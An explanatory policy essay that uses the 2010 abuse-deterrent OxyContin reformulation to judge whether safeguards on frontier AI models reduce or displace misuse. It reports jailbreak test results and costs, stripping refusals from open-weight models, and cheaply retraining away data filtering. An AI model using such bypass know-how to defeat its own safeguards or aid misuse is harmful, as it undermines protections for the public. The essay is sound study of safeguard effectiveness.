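# Whether safeguards on highly capable AI models reduce misuse or shift it, judged by the record of abuse-deterrent opioids

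## Safeguards added to a pill or a model whose full strength remains

Some products are useful and dangerous for the same reason. An opioid painkiller relieves severe pain by acting on the brain, and some people take it for the euphoria that the same action produces. An AI model that can find a security flaw for a programmer who wants to repair it can also find that flaw for a thief. A maker who does not want to weaken such a product can add a layered safeguard, which is a protection placed on top of the product that leaves its full capability underneath. People stopped by the safeguard may give up, find a way around it, or turn to another drug or model, which may be milder or worse, and the effect on total harm depends on which they do. In August 2010, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin replaced it with a version that was harder to abuse, and there is now more than a decade of evidence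 on the effects. Evidence for AI models is only beginning to come in.

### The OxyContin tablet before and after 2010

OxyContin is a brand of oxycodone, an opioid similar to morphine. Purdue Pharma introduced it in 1996, and its selling point was that one tablet relieved pain for twelve hours. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, by Alpert, Powell and Pacula, explains how this advantage made the drug easy to abuse. To last twelve hours, a tablet had to contain a large amount of oxycodone, which it released slowly only if swallowed whole. Crushing or dissolving the tablet released the entire dose at once. People who wanted the strongest effect chewed, snorted or injected the crushed drug. Alpert and colleagues call this arguably the most dangerous way to abuse OxyContin, because so strong a dose raises the risk of both addiction and overdose.

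According to a 2015 memorandum from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines, the original label already warned that crushed, chewed or broken tablets could release a potentially toxic dose. Yet FDA officials had at first expected the slow release to deter abusers, as Alpert and colleagues recount, and the same label wrongly said the drug had a lower potential for abuse.

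The FDA approved a new OxyContin tablet in April 2010, and Purdue stopped shipping the old one to pharmacies that August. The new tablet is harder to crush, break or dissolve, and in water it turns into a thick gel that is difficult to inject, according to the FDA (2013). The active drug stayed the same, so patients who took the tablet as directed got the same medicine as before. Purdue's studies showed that the body absorbed oxycodone from the two tablets to a comparable degree, and the FDA therefore required no new clinical trials before approval. In surveys, OxyContin misuse fell by about 40 percent over the following years.

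Taking more tablets than the doctor prescribed is a kind of abuse that needs no crushing, as *I.M. Matters* (2010), a publication of the American College of Physicians, pointed out to doctors in the month of the approval. The FDA's guidance to drug makers, *Abuse-Deterrent Opioids* (2015), describes swallowing several intact tablets or capsules as the most common form of opioid abuse, and one that no technology had yet proved able to deter. Opioid medicines "must in the end be able to deliver the opioid to the patient", and a tablet that releases its dose in the stomach of someone in pain will release it in anyone's stomach. The agency repeats the point on its current public page, *Abuse-Deterrent Opioid Analgesics*, and adds that such a product can still lead to addiction, overdose or death.

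The new OxyContin belongs to a wider family of abuse-deterrent formulations, which the 2015 guidance sorts by how they work:

- Physical and chemical barriers resist crushing, or resist the solvents that would draw the drug out. OxyContin's hard, gelling tablet is of this type.
- Some products combine the opioid with an antagonist, a substance that blocks its effect. The antagonist stays inactive in a tablet swallowed whole and goes to work if someone crushes the tablet to snort or inject it.
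- Aversive ingredients cause an unpleasant effect, such as irritation of the nose, when someone tampers with the product or takes too much.
- Delivery systems such as an implant under the skin give a user little to tamper with.
- New molecules and prodrugs change the chemistry itself. A prodrug becomes active only after enzymes in the body have converted it.

One further category covers combinations of these methods, and another covers novel approaches that fit none of the other types. A formulation in any category counts as abuse-deterrent if it meaningfully deters abuse, even if it doesn't fully prevent it. A maker can generally show this only by comparing the formulation with another product.

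### Refusals, classifiers and account enforcement

The AI models discussed here are large programs trained on enormous amounts of text. They answer requests in words or computer code, and the newest can work on a long task for days. A model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, store what it has learned. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop a biological weapon.

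The most basic protection is refusal training, in which the developer takes a model that already has its general abilities and trains it further to decline dangerous requests. This changes what the model tends to do much more than what it can do. Developers rely on this difference in their own tests. For example, when Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, measures how far a new model could help with weapons, it uses a "helpful-only" version without the trained refusals. It expects that version's dangerous abilities to be broadly similar to those of the finished product.

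A safety classifier is a smaller AI system, separate from the model, that reads each request and answer and stops the exchange if either looks dangerous. Its designer has to decide how readily it should block. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", which means the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. A wide margin can also limit the harm when a user tricks the classifier, because the user may reach only the harmless material that the margin covers. Techniques for getting forbidden answers out of a model are called jailbreaks. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole range of harmful behavior with one method.

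Account enforcement comes later still, when the provider reviews past traffic for patterns of abuse and closes the accounts responsible. This can catch a project that a user has spread over many innocent-looking requests, which a classifier judging one exchange at a time may miss. The review requires records, and Anthropic now keeps all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days by default for this purpose. However, a banned person may open another account.

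How much of this protection survives depends on who holds the weights. A closed model runs on computers belonging to its developer or a cloud partner. Every request passes through the classifiers, and the developer can quickly tighten them or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with one of its models for nearly three weeks in June 2026. An open-weight model is a set of files that anyone can download, run and alter. The files include the trained refusals, but not the classifiers or the account system, so those are missing unless the new operator installs some. Users can also train the refusals away, and no developer can recall the copies. Closed models with safeguards therefore share the market with open-weight models that have weaker protection or none.

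### One model in two versions: Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 together on 9 June 2026, at the same price. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a technical account of their abilities and risks, both have the same underlying weights. They differ in who may use them and in their safeguards, which Anthropic can lift separately without changing the underlying model. Fable 5 is for the general public. Mythos 5 went at first to a small group of organizations that defend important software, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned a third arrangement for selected biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted but the cybersecurity ones still in place.

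Fable 5's new classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model, and work on building frontier AI systems. When a request triggers a classifier in Anthropic's own apps, an older and weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead, and the user sees a notice of the change. For developers, the API blocks such requests unless they set up a fallback themselves. Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95 percent of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions the model performed effectively as well as Mythos 5.

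Some test results in the system card give an idea of how much capability the fallback takes away. In a test of turning known Firefox crashes into working attacks, with some of the browser's usual defenses absent, Mythos 5 with its safeguards off succeeded in 88.4 percent of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8 percent. On a second test, which awards up to 16 points for progress towards a full attack on Chrome's engine, Mythos 5 averaged 10.75 and Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described Opus 4.8 as lacking the reasoning to complete such high-risk requests. That is roughly right for the Firefox test but too strong for the Chrome test, where Opus 4.8 got about half as far as Mythos 5. The gap between a guarded capability and its nearest replacement therefore varies with the task.

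Safeguards leave the model's full abilities intact, so someone who stole the weights would have those abilities without the safeguards. Anthropic judged that a highly sophisticated, well-resourced state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching the unprotected biology abilities, though it did not believe such states were making this a priority.

Anthropic kept this design in the September successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which its *System Card* (2026) again presents as one model in two forms. According to Anthropic's product page for *Claude Fable 5.2*, November's Fable 5.2 still sends many cybersecurity and biology requests to weaker models, but security teams and life scientists can apply for adjusted safeguards.

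### Giving up, bypass and substitution

Take everyone whose intended use a safeguard blocks. Each of them can do one of three things, and the size of each group matters along with the harm its members go on to do. Some notation helps:

- g is the share who give up.
- b is the share who bypass the safeguard and get the forbidden use out of the protected product after all.
- s is the share who switch to a substitute.
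- v is the relative harm of a bypass: the harm a person does that way, divided by the harm he or she would have done with the unprotected product.
- r is the relative harm of the substitute, on the same scale.

The three shares add up to one, so g + b + s = 1. People who give up contribute no further harm. Harm after the safeguard is then R times the harm before it, where

R = b·v + s·r

The safeguard has reduced harm if R is below 1 and increased it if R is above 1.

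Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 percent of the blocked people give up, 20 percent get past the safeguard and 50 percent switch to a substitute, and that a bypass restores the full harm. Then g = 0.3, b = 0.2, s = 0.5 and v = 1, which gives R = 0.2 + 0.5r. If the substitute does half the harm of the original (r = 0.5), R is 0.45, so the safeguard removes 55 percent of the harm even though 70 percent of the people bypass it or switch. If the substitute does more than 1.6 times the harm of the original (r > 1.6), the safeguard increases total harm.

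When v = 1, that break-even point equals 1 + g/s, which here is 1 + 0.3/0.5 = 1.6. The more people give up rather than switch, the more harmful the substitute can be before the safeguard increases total harm. If nobody gives up, any substitute more harmful than the original makes the safeguard increase total harm, however few people manage to break it.

A safeguard that fewer people can defeat is not necessarily a better one. If the maker strengthens the product so that the share of people who bypass its safeguard falls from 20 to 10 percent, but the newly blocked 10 percent all switch to another product, their misuse continues there.

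| Relative harm of the substitute (r) | R with b = 0.2 and s = 0.5 | R with b = 0.1 and s = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 2.0 | 1.20 | 1.30 |

The stronger product does better only if the substitute is less harmful than the bypass it replaces. At r = 1.5, the improvement cancels the small benefit there was. If the newly blocked people gave up instead of switching to the substitute, the stronger product would do better in every row.

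The value of v can be below or above 1. An OxyContin user who can no longer crush tablets and swallows extra ones instead still gets the drug from the protected product, so this counts as a bypass, but it is probably less dangerous because the oxycodone arrives slowly. The FDA's guidance describes a case where v could exceed 1, in which a formulation that stops snorting but not injection may lead people to inject, with a greater risk of spreading infectious disease. For an AI model, v is low when a jailbreak yields only a fragment of what the user wanted and close to 1 when the jailbreak is universal.

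AI developers usually approach r through uplift, meaning what a person can do with a model beyond what other available tools allow. If a freely available model would serve the person just as well, the guarded model provides no uplift and r is close to 1. Fable 5 makes substitution slightly harder to account for, because a blocked user who accepts the answer from Opus 4.8 has switched to a substitute that the provider supplied.

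R averages the responses of the people the safeguard blocks as if they were all equally dangerous. If a few of them would have done most of the harm, each person's response should count in proportion to the harm that person would have done. People who were already swallowing tablets whole face no new obstacle, so their harm has to be added to the total separately.

The formula also follows a fixed group of people, while new ones keep arriving. Someone who would have started on crushed OxyContin in 2014, but didn't because the old tablet was gone, isn't counted in g, b or s. Leaving such people out makes a safeguard look worse than it is. The formula can also make a safeguard look better than it is, if suppliers who grow by serving the people who switched go on to recruit others who had never used the original product. Finally, r rises as open-weight models improve, so a safeguard that is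 worthwhile in its first year may not be in its third.

Finally, R measures only the harm from misuse, not the burden on legitimate users. Under the FDA's guidance, some opioids without abuse-deterrent properties must remain available, because patients who are in hospice care or have difficulty swallowing may need a medicine they can crush or take in solution. Fable 5's safeguards mostly burdened biologists. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked, including everyday questions about symptoms and lab results. In the company's tests, an August update cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85 percent. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

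## How hard the safeguards are to defeat in tests

Tamper resistance is how much time, money or skill it takes to defeat a product's safeguard and misuse the product. Testers can measure it before a new painkiller or AI model is released by trying to defeat the safeguard themselves. The term is common in AI research, but the FDA avoids it for drugs because it already refers to packaging. The circumvention rate is the share of would-be misusers who get past the safeguard. It depends on how many of them will make the effort required, which nobody can observe until the product is in use.

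### Three kinds of test for a pill

The FDA's 2015 guidance sorts premarket studies into three categories. In Category 1, laboratory technicians use simple and sophisticated physical and chemical methods to try to destroy the tablet's protection, and do the same to a comparison product. They record how much effort each method takes and how much opioid comes out. The stated goal is to keep testing until the protection fails, at which point more elaborate methods are unnecessary.

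Category 2 studies measure drug levels in the blood. Volunteers take the intact product, a comparison drug, and the product tampered with by whichever method released the most opioid in the laboratory. Researchers then track the concentration over the following hours. They look at how high it peaks and also at how fast it rises, because a drug that acts faster is generally more attractive to people who abuse drugs.

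Purdue's measurements for OxyContin appear in *Abuse Potential, Pharmacokinetics, Pharmacodynamics, and Safety of Intranasally Administered Crushed Oxycodone HCl*, by Harris, Perrino and colleagues (2014). Recreational opioid users snorted 30 milligrams of oxycodone in several forms. The finely crushed new tablet produced an average peak of 29.4 nanograms per milliliter of blood, compared with 59.6 for the crushed original. The median time to the peak was about 2.1 hours instead of 1.1. The new tablet therefore slowed the drug's absorption without much reducing the total amount absorbed.

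In category 3, experienced users rate how much they like the drug. The FDA prefers subjects who take opioids recreationally, know the route under study and are generally not physically dependent. They must first show they can tell the drug from a placebo. Each then tries all the products in random order, ideally without knowing which is which, and marks a scale from 0 (strong disliking) to 100 (strong liking), with 50 as neutral. The main result is the highest score each product reaches.

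Let C be the average peak score for the unprotected drug, T the score for the tampered abuse-deterrent version and P the score for placebo. The trial counts as valid only if C exceeds P by a margin of at least 15 points, since a drug that users barely prefer to placebo leaves little liking for a formulation to remove. The reduction in liking is then

reduction = (C − T) / (C − 50) × 100 percent

The formula measures from 50 because that is the neutral score, where no liking is left. The guidance doesn't set one minimum reduction for all products, so the maker has to choose a threshold and write it into the study plan beforehand.

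The OxyContin label on the FDA's website reports the results of the same snorting trial. The average peak score was 80.4 for the finely crushed new tablet and 94.0 for the crushed original. The formula gives a reduction of about 31 percent, and the new tablet's score is still well on the "liking" side of the scale. When asked whether they would take the drug again, the subjects gave average scores of 64.0 for the new tablet and 89.6 for the original.

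Individual responses varied widely around these averages. Of the 28 people in the comparison, 12 liked the new tablet no less than the old one, while 8 liked it at least 50 percent less. Some of the difference may have come from subjects taking in less of the new tablet, because 10 lost granules of it from their nostrils, compared with 2 for the original. Being awkward to snort is part of the new tablet's protection, so this loss isn't necessarily a flaw in the trial.

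Harris and colleagues also asked the subjects to choose hypothetically between another dose and sums of money up to $50. They valued the new tablet significantly less than the old one. This part of the trial at least offered an alternative to the drug, although it was cash and not another opioid.

### What a label may claim

The new OxyContin went on sale with no claim about abuse on its label. According to the FDA's 2015 memorandum, the snorting trial ended three days after the agency approved the tablet in April 2010. Purdue applied for a claim in September 2012, and the agency granted it in April 2013. The label now describes properties "expected to reduce abuse via the intranasal route" and to make injection difficult. According to the label, abuse by snorting, injection, or mouth is still possible.

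The word "expected" is deliberate because, under the FDA's guidance, results from the three categories can support only a prediction about a particular route of abuse. Laboratory results alone may be enough for a claim about injection. A maker who wants to state that the product has reduced abuse also needs category 4 evidence, from studies after marketing. The agency may require a new label if abusers learn to overcome the protection. It also has makers describe their laboratory tests only in general terms, so that abusers can't use the label as instructions for defeating the protection.

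### The hours and dollars behind a universal jailbreak

Most tests of AI safeguards resemble category 1. Testers attack the model and count the hours or dollars until they have a universal jailbreak.

In July 2026, the research organization FAR.AI published one such comparison, *AI Security Leaderboard*, by Timm, Struppek and colleagues. They tested four leading models on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. They built their attacks from 67 components, most adapted from public sources. A computer assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and experts composed another 500. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded more than 75 percent of the time in at least one domain.

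| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

Expert guidance greatly raised the success rate, but mostly where random search had already succeeded. A cheap automated test can therefore locate a model's weak points even if it understates how weak they are. Newer models did not always have stronger safeguards. Grok 4.5 no longer had the universal jailbreaks for biology that experts found in Grok 4.3, but random search found more universal jailbreaks overall in Grok 4.5 than in Grok 4.3.

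Timm and colleagues could calculate only a minimum cost for the two models with zeros, and they warn that passing the test does not guarantee security. They left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which tend to be more powerful and more expensive. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has developed such an attack. In February 2026, AISI announced that it could automatically generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

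AISI's own tests usually measure how long experts must work to defeat the safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. According to the summary of a talk by Xander Davies, *State of Jailbreaks*, the time needed for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, though the AISI team of attackers he leads had broken every system it tested. The improvement was uneven. Getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours, but other harmful content took 10 minutes, and open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Because more capable models were not reliably harder to break, Davies credited the gains to engineering effort.

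The most recent time is about six hours, which Davies's team needed to get hacking tips out of what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026). FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in either of the OpenAI models it tested, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests had different aims and methods, so the results don't contradict each other, but a score for tamper resistance clearly depends on who is attacking and what they are allowed to try.

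### What a bypass delivers

The hours and dollars are relevant to b, the share of people who bypass the safeguard, but they don't measure how much capability a bypass delivers, which determines v, the bypass's relative harm.

For open-weight models, researchers can measure this directly by comparing the guarded model with a copy whose refusals they have removed. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, call the difference between the two the safety gap. They estimate a model's effective dangerous capability by multiplying its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of relevant knowledge by the share of dangerous requests it complies with.

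Removing a model's safeguards exposes more dangerous capability when the model knows more. Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in two families of models, Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5, with between 0.5 and 405 billion parameters. The gap between the guarded and stripped versions widened as the models grew. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 70 percent of the test questions correctly and complies with 10 percent of dangerous requests when guarded and 90 percent when stripped. Its score, which is accuracy multiplied by compliance, rises from 0.07 to 0.63, a gap of 0.56. For a weaker model with 40 percent accuracy and the same compliance rates, the gap is 0.32.

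The two removal methods in the study differed in how well the stripped model still answered ordinary questions, and a method that damages the model would push v below 1. The test's knowledge questions are also harmless stand-ins, and a model that picks the right option may still be little help to someone doing laboratory work. AISI's trends report comes closer to practical work. It found that models were up to 90 percent better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments, though this measures the model's advice and not what a novice manages to do with it.

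A human uplift trial is meant to measure how much a model improves people's performance on a task. Researchers give some participants the model and others only ordinary tools, such as a search engine, then compare the results. Testing a safeguard as well requires three groups: one with ordinary tools, one with the unguarded model and one with the guarded model. The results can then be interpreted in the same way as those of the FDA's liking trials. If the unguarded model does not clearly improve performance over ordinary tools, there is no clear uplift for the safeguard to remove. If it does, the safeguard's effect is the share of that improvement that disappears in the guarded group.

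Trials of this kind are much harder to run than a search for jailbreaks because they need many participants and safe substitutes for dangerous tasks. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), who drew up an international agenda for AI safety research in Singapore, list uplift studies among the priorities for biological and chemical security.

### Capabilities left out of the training data

The safeguards described so far are added to a finished product. An AI developer can also try to keep a dangerous capability from forming by removing the relevant material from the data before training begins. Breaking a refusal only gives access to abilities the model already has, so someone who wants the missing capability would have to teach it to the model.

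The main test of this idea on language models is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, August 2025), which trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Some were trained on all the data, and others on data without documents that might bear on biological threats. The strictest filter removed about 8 percent of the documents in the main training phase. The models trained on filtered data did much worse on questions about the removed subject but no worse on unrelated ones.

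O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps (small adjustments of the weights) and 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of relevant text, more than ten times what safeguards added after training withstood. But the models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it with the question, for example through a search tool. None of the defenses in the study withstood further training combined with supplied information.

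Other assessments also found that filtering lasted longer than the alternatives. In a November update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) noted that developers can also try to make a finished model "unlearn" a subject, but that others had reversed this with fewer than 100 training examples. In July 2026, the Singapore agenda described filtering as "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release".

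Even the safeguards that are hardest to remove can be removed with few resources, as a study from October 2026 showed. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), several of them at AISI, trained models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins in the training data. These models learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text.

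The filter mainly affected performance on viral proteins, and its effect grew with model size. In one test, the models predicted the effects of mutations. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36 percent as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99 percent as much on other proteins. But a single family, the retroviruses, accounted for most of the largest model's lost ability to model viral sequences.

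Further training on the missing proteins then restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one advanced chip and cost $47 to $79. Maiwald and colleagues also estimated that reversing the 2025 safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing time, even though the filtered language models were more than ten times as resistant as the alternatives.

Retraining a model takes data and skill as well as computing time. Maiwald and colleagues point out that their estimate assumes suitable training data is at hand, and add that some people lack the skill. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* similarly describes filtering as slowing or deterring adversaries without blocking them outright. However, according to *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, filtered biological models may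 still contain signals relevant to misuse, which researchers can bring out with simple methods.

Filtering also works only where dangerous knowledge can be separated from useful knowledge. Bengio, Clare and colleagues give coding as a case where it can't. A developer could still sell most customers a model that knows little about dangerous viruses, but a model that knew little about software would lose much of its value.

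### Why a strong test result does not establish less misuse

Suppose a developer raises the time needed to find a jailbreak from 10 minutes to 7 hours. If most would-be misusers would persist for an hour or two, nearly all of them now fail. But if most would quit after 5 minutes anyway, and the rest are ready to spend weeks, the circumvention rate hardly changes. The test result is the same in both cases. It also measures the time needed to find a jailbreak, which one person can spend on behalf of many others if the method spreads before the developer blocks it.

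A test of one product also can't show what people do when they fail. In the formula for R, it gives information about b and v, but not about g (the share who give up), s (the share who switch) or r (the relative harm of what they switch to). For example, a person who gets nowhere with Claude Fable 5 could turn to Grok 4.5, where a universal jailbreak costs about $58 to find, according to FAR.AI's leaderboard. Timm and colleagues warn that malicious users "could potentially shop around" in this way. The leaderboard does not measure whether Grok's answers would be as useful to them as Claude's.

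The people in these tests differ from the people who misuse the drugs or the models. The OxyContin trial that measured how much subjects liked the drug excluded anyone physically dependent on opioids, though dependent users have the strongest reason to get around the tablet's deterrent or buy another drug. The subjects also received their doses free and already crushed. AI testers are more skilled than the typical misuser, so the hours they take to defeat a safeguard probably overstate how easily a novice would succeed alone. Those hours are also little guide to whether a well-funded group could succeed by trying for months.

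Finally, a test covers only the methods of misuse its designers chose. A trial of snorting gives no information about people who swallow tablets whole, and testing a model against a fixed set of jailbreaks gives none about jailbreaks invented later.

The FDA wrote in 2015 that it had limited data linking test results before approval to abuse afterwards, and it listed the link between liking scores and abuse in the community as a subject for further research. Bengio and colleagues reported "important evidence gaps" about how well AI safeguards work in the real world, partly because models change too fast for anyone to collect systematic data. For OxyContin, the FDA required Purdue to study whether the new tablet actually reduced abuse, addiction, overdose and death.

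## What OxyContin users did after the 2010 reformulation

Self-reported misuse of OxyContin in the United States fell by about 40 percent between 2010 and 2014. That figure covers only one brand of painkiller, so it doesn't show whether people gave up opioids or switched to another drug. To find out, researchers had to ask the users themselves. They did much of this work at drug treatment centers, where people who had abused OxyContin were easiest to find.

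### A steep fall, then a plateau

Theodore Cicero, Matthew Ellis and Hilary Surratt published an early account as a letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in July 2012. *Drug Reformulations Lead to Shifting Patterns of Abuse* (Gaffney, 2012) reported that OxyContin abuse had dropped significantly by the first quarter of that year. In a conclusion that the Drug Policy Alliance quoted in a press statement, Cicero and his colleagues wrote that users had replaced the new tablet with other opioids and with heroin, "a drug that may pose a much greater overall risk to public health".

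*Abuse-Deterrent Formulations and the Prescription Opioid Abuse Epidemic in the United States* (Cicero and Ellis, 2015) is based on anonymous questionnaires from 10,784 people who entered treatment programs in 48 states between January 2009 and June 2014. All had a diagnosis of opioid use disorder, and their main drug was a prescription opioid or heroin. Of those surveyed in the first half of 2009, 45.1 percent had abused OxyContin in the previous month. The share fell to 26.0 percent by the second half of 2012, then stayed between 25 and 30 percent until the study ended, almost four years after the old tablet left the market.

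These are shares of the people entering treatment, and the makeup of that group was changing. Suppose 45 of every 100 entrants had used OxyContin, and then 50 heroin users who had never used it began to enter too. The share would drop to 45 in 150, or 30 percent, even if nobody stopped using OxyContin. Heroin use among the entrants did rise significantly over the period, which may explain some of the fall. The national decline of about 40 percent doesn't have this problem, and its similar size suggests that most of the fall was real.

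A study in *The Journal of Pain*, which American Medical News (2013) summarized, measured OxyContin abuse by route among people assessed for substance abuse treatment. After the reformulation, abuse fell 49 percent overall. Non-oral abuse fell 71 percent, as expected with a tablet that resists crushing. Oral abuse also fell, by 27 percent, even though a harder tablet does little to stop someone from swallowing it whole.

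Some of those people may have been chewing the old tablet, and the new one is harder to chew. Apart from that, the 27 percent fall in abuse by mouth looks like a rough measure of everything else that was reducing OxyContin abuse in those years. If the same background trend applied to snorting and injecting, 73 percent of that abuse would have remained without the reformulation, but only 29 percent did. The reformulation would then account for a fall of about 60 percent (1 − 0.29/0.73), which is still large. This estimate is crude because people who moved from snorting to swallowing would have increased abuse by mouth and hidden part of the background decline.

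### What people in treatment did instead

To find out where the missing OxyContin users had gone, Cicero and Ellis questioned a subset of 244 people in more detail in May and June 2014. Of these, 153 had abused the original tablet at some point in their lives. They answered a question about whether the new formulation had affected their choice of drugs:

| Answer | People | Share of all 153 | Share without the light users |
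|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced OxyContin with other drugs | 51 | 33% | 48% |
| Continued to abuse OxyContin | 51 | 33% | 48% |
| Stopped using all drugs to get high | 5 | 3% | 5% |
| Had not used OxyContin enough for it to matter | 46 | 30% | not counted |

The last column excludes the 46 people for whom the reformulation made little difference. Of the other 107, as many replaced OxyContin as kept using it, and each of these groups was ten times as large as the group that stopped.

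Of the 37 people who switched drugs and gave an answer specific enough to classify, 26 switched to heroin. This is the source of the often-repeated figure of 70 percent. Those 26 were 17 percent of all 153 former users of the old tablet, though the share would be somewhat higher if some of the 14 switchers whose answers couldn't be classified also chose heroin. Far fewer people switched to other prescription opioids, and only one switched to a drug that wasn't an opioid.

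Seventeen of the 26 said they chose heroin because it was cheaper and easier to get than other opioids, and 10 said they wanted a stronger high than prescription opioids still gave them. One said it "became easier to find heroin than good Oxys".

The reformulation can't explain all of the growth in heroin use. Cicero and Ellis put the rise among people entering treatment at 11.0 percent in 2011, the first full year of the new tablet, and at an average of 2.5 percent per half-year from 2012 to 2014, when OxyContin abuse had already leveled off. They concluded that the new tablet may have hastened a move to heroin that many users of prescription opioids were already making. It is also hard to separate people who switched to heroin from those who added it, since 82.3 percent of the heroin users in the larger survey had abused prescription opioids in the same month.

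The 3 percent figure for people who stopped is the least reliable in the table. Someone who gave up opioids in 2010 and stayed off them had no reason to enter a program for opioid use disorder years later, so the study would have included few such people, which makes g, the share who give up, look too small. It also missed anyone who had switched to heroin and died, which makes s, the share who switch, look too small. Cicero and Ellis warn that their results may not apply to recreational users or to people who don't seek treatment. The interviews also required an internet connection, and only 56 percent of those invited took part.

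Pain News Network's *Did OxyContin's Reformulation Really Lead to More Heroin Use?* describes a study that found no statistically significant effect of the reformulation on heroin use, and a net reduction in the odds of starting it. The study concluded that people who had misused OxyContin before the change were not relatively more likely to take up heroin afterwards. This can be true even though some people did replace OxyContin with heroin, as they told interviewers. The interviews had no comparison group, so they can't show whether former OxyContin users as a group took up more heroin than they would have without the reformulation.

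### How many got past the new tablet

Of the people interviewed, 88 had used both the old and the new tablet to get high. They fell into three groups:

- 38 people (43 percent) had mainly snorted or injected the old tablet and now mainly swallowed the new one.
- 30 people (34 percent) had defeated the new tablet's protection and went on snorting or injecting it.
- 20 people (23 percent) had mainly swallowed the old tablet and went on swallowing the new one.

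The 34 percent figure imperfectly measures circumvention because it includes 20 people whom the safeguard never blocked and leaves out everyone who abandoned OxyContin without trying the new version. Of the 68 people who had snorted or injected the old tablet and then used the new one, 30 (44 percent) defeated it. Those 30 people make up 20 percent of the 153 who had ever abused the old tablet. The rate among people the new tablet blocked should lie between 20 and 44 percent, at least in this sample.

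A rate in that range is high for a product that had done well in the laboratory. The people in treatment were dependent on opioids and had years to practice, and some found instructions on the internet, so not all of them had to work out a method themselves. One called the research "time consuming, but it worked". Cicero and Ellis thought a safeguard could become laborious enough that many users would take the drug another way or switch to a different one, and described this as the best outcome any abuse-deterrent formulation could achieve.

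Outside this study, good field measurements are scarce. In *Motivations, perceived risk, and tampering of XTAMPZA ER and abuse-deterrent opioid drugs*, Burkett, Dart and Black (2025) asked 628 adults who had used oxycodone or hydrocodone products non-medically how they tampered with a newer abuse-deterrent opioid and three similar products. Burkett and colleagues nonetheless say little is known about how people use and abuse such drugs in the real world.

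The interviews do allow a rough trial of the formula for R, the harm after a safeguard divided by the harm before it. Without the light users, g is about 0.05, and b and s (the shares who bypass and who switch) are each about 0.48. This counts everyone who continued with OxyContin as having bypassed the safeguard, although some had been swallowing the tablets all along. Setting R = 1 and solving for r, the relative harm of the substitute, gives the break-even point:

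r = (1 − b·v) / s

If every bypass restored the full harm (v = 1), a substitute only 10 percent more harmful than the old OxyContin would cancel the benefit. But 38 of the 68 blocked people who stayed with OxyContin switched to swallowing it, which is probably less dangerous. If swallowing does half the harm of snorting or injecting, v averages 0.72, and the substitute would have to be about 1.4 times as harmful as the old OxyContin to cancel the benefit.

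The result depends heavily on g, the share of blocked people who gave up. If g had been 30 percent, and the rest had divided evenly between bypass and substitution, the safeguard would have increased total harm only if the substitute was more than 2.1 times as harmful as the original drug. A study of people in treatment measures most of the formula tolerably well but g badly, so its data are compatible with the reformulation having done either considerable good or harm.

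### Fewer prescriptions as a rival explanation

The number of OxyContin tablets in circulation was also changing, which could itself affect rates of abuse. *The effect of an abuse-deterrent opioid formulation (OxyContin) on opioid abuse-related outcomes* (2016), whose authors included Purdue employees, brought together ten studies and adjusted the results for changes in prescribing. From one year before the reformulation to three years after it, OxyContin abuse fell by 48 percent in data from poison centers, by 32 percent in a national system covering people in drug treatment, and by 27 percent among people with an OxyContin prescription.

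Adjusting for the number of prescriptions shows whether each prescription leads to less abuse than before. This avoids attributing the effects of a general decline in opioid prescribing to the reformulation, but it can also understate what the reformulation did. If abusers stopped asking doctors for OxyContin because they could no longer crush it, the reformulation itself reduced prescriptions, and the adjustment removes that part of its effect.

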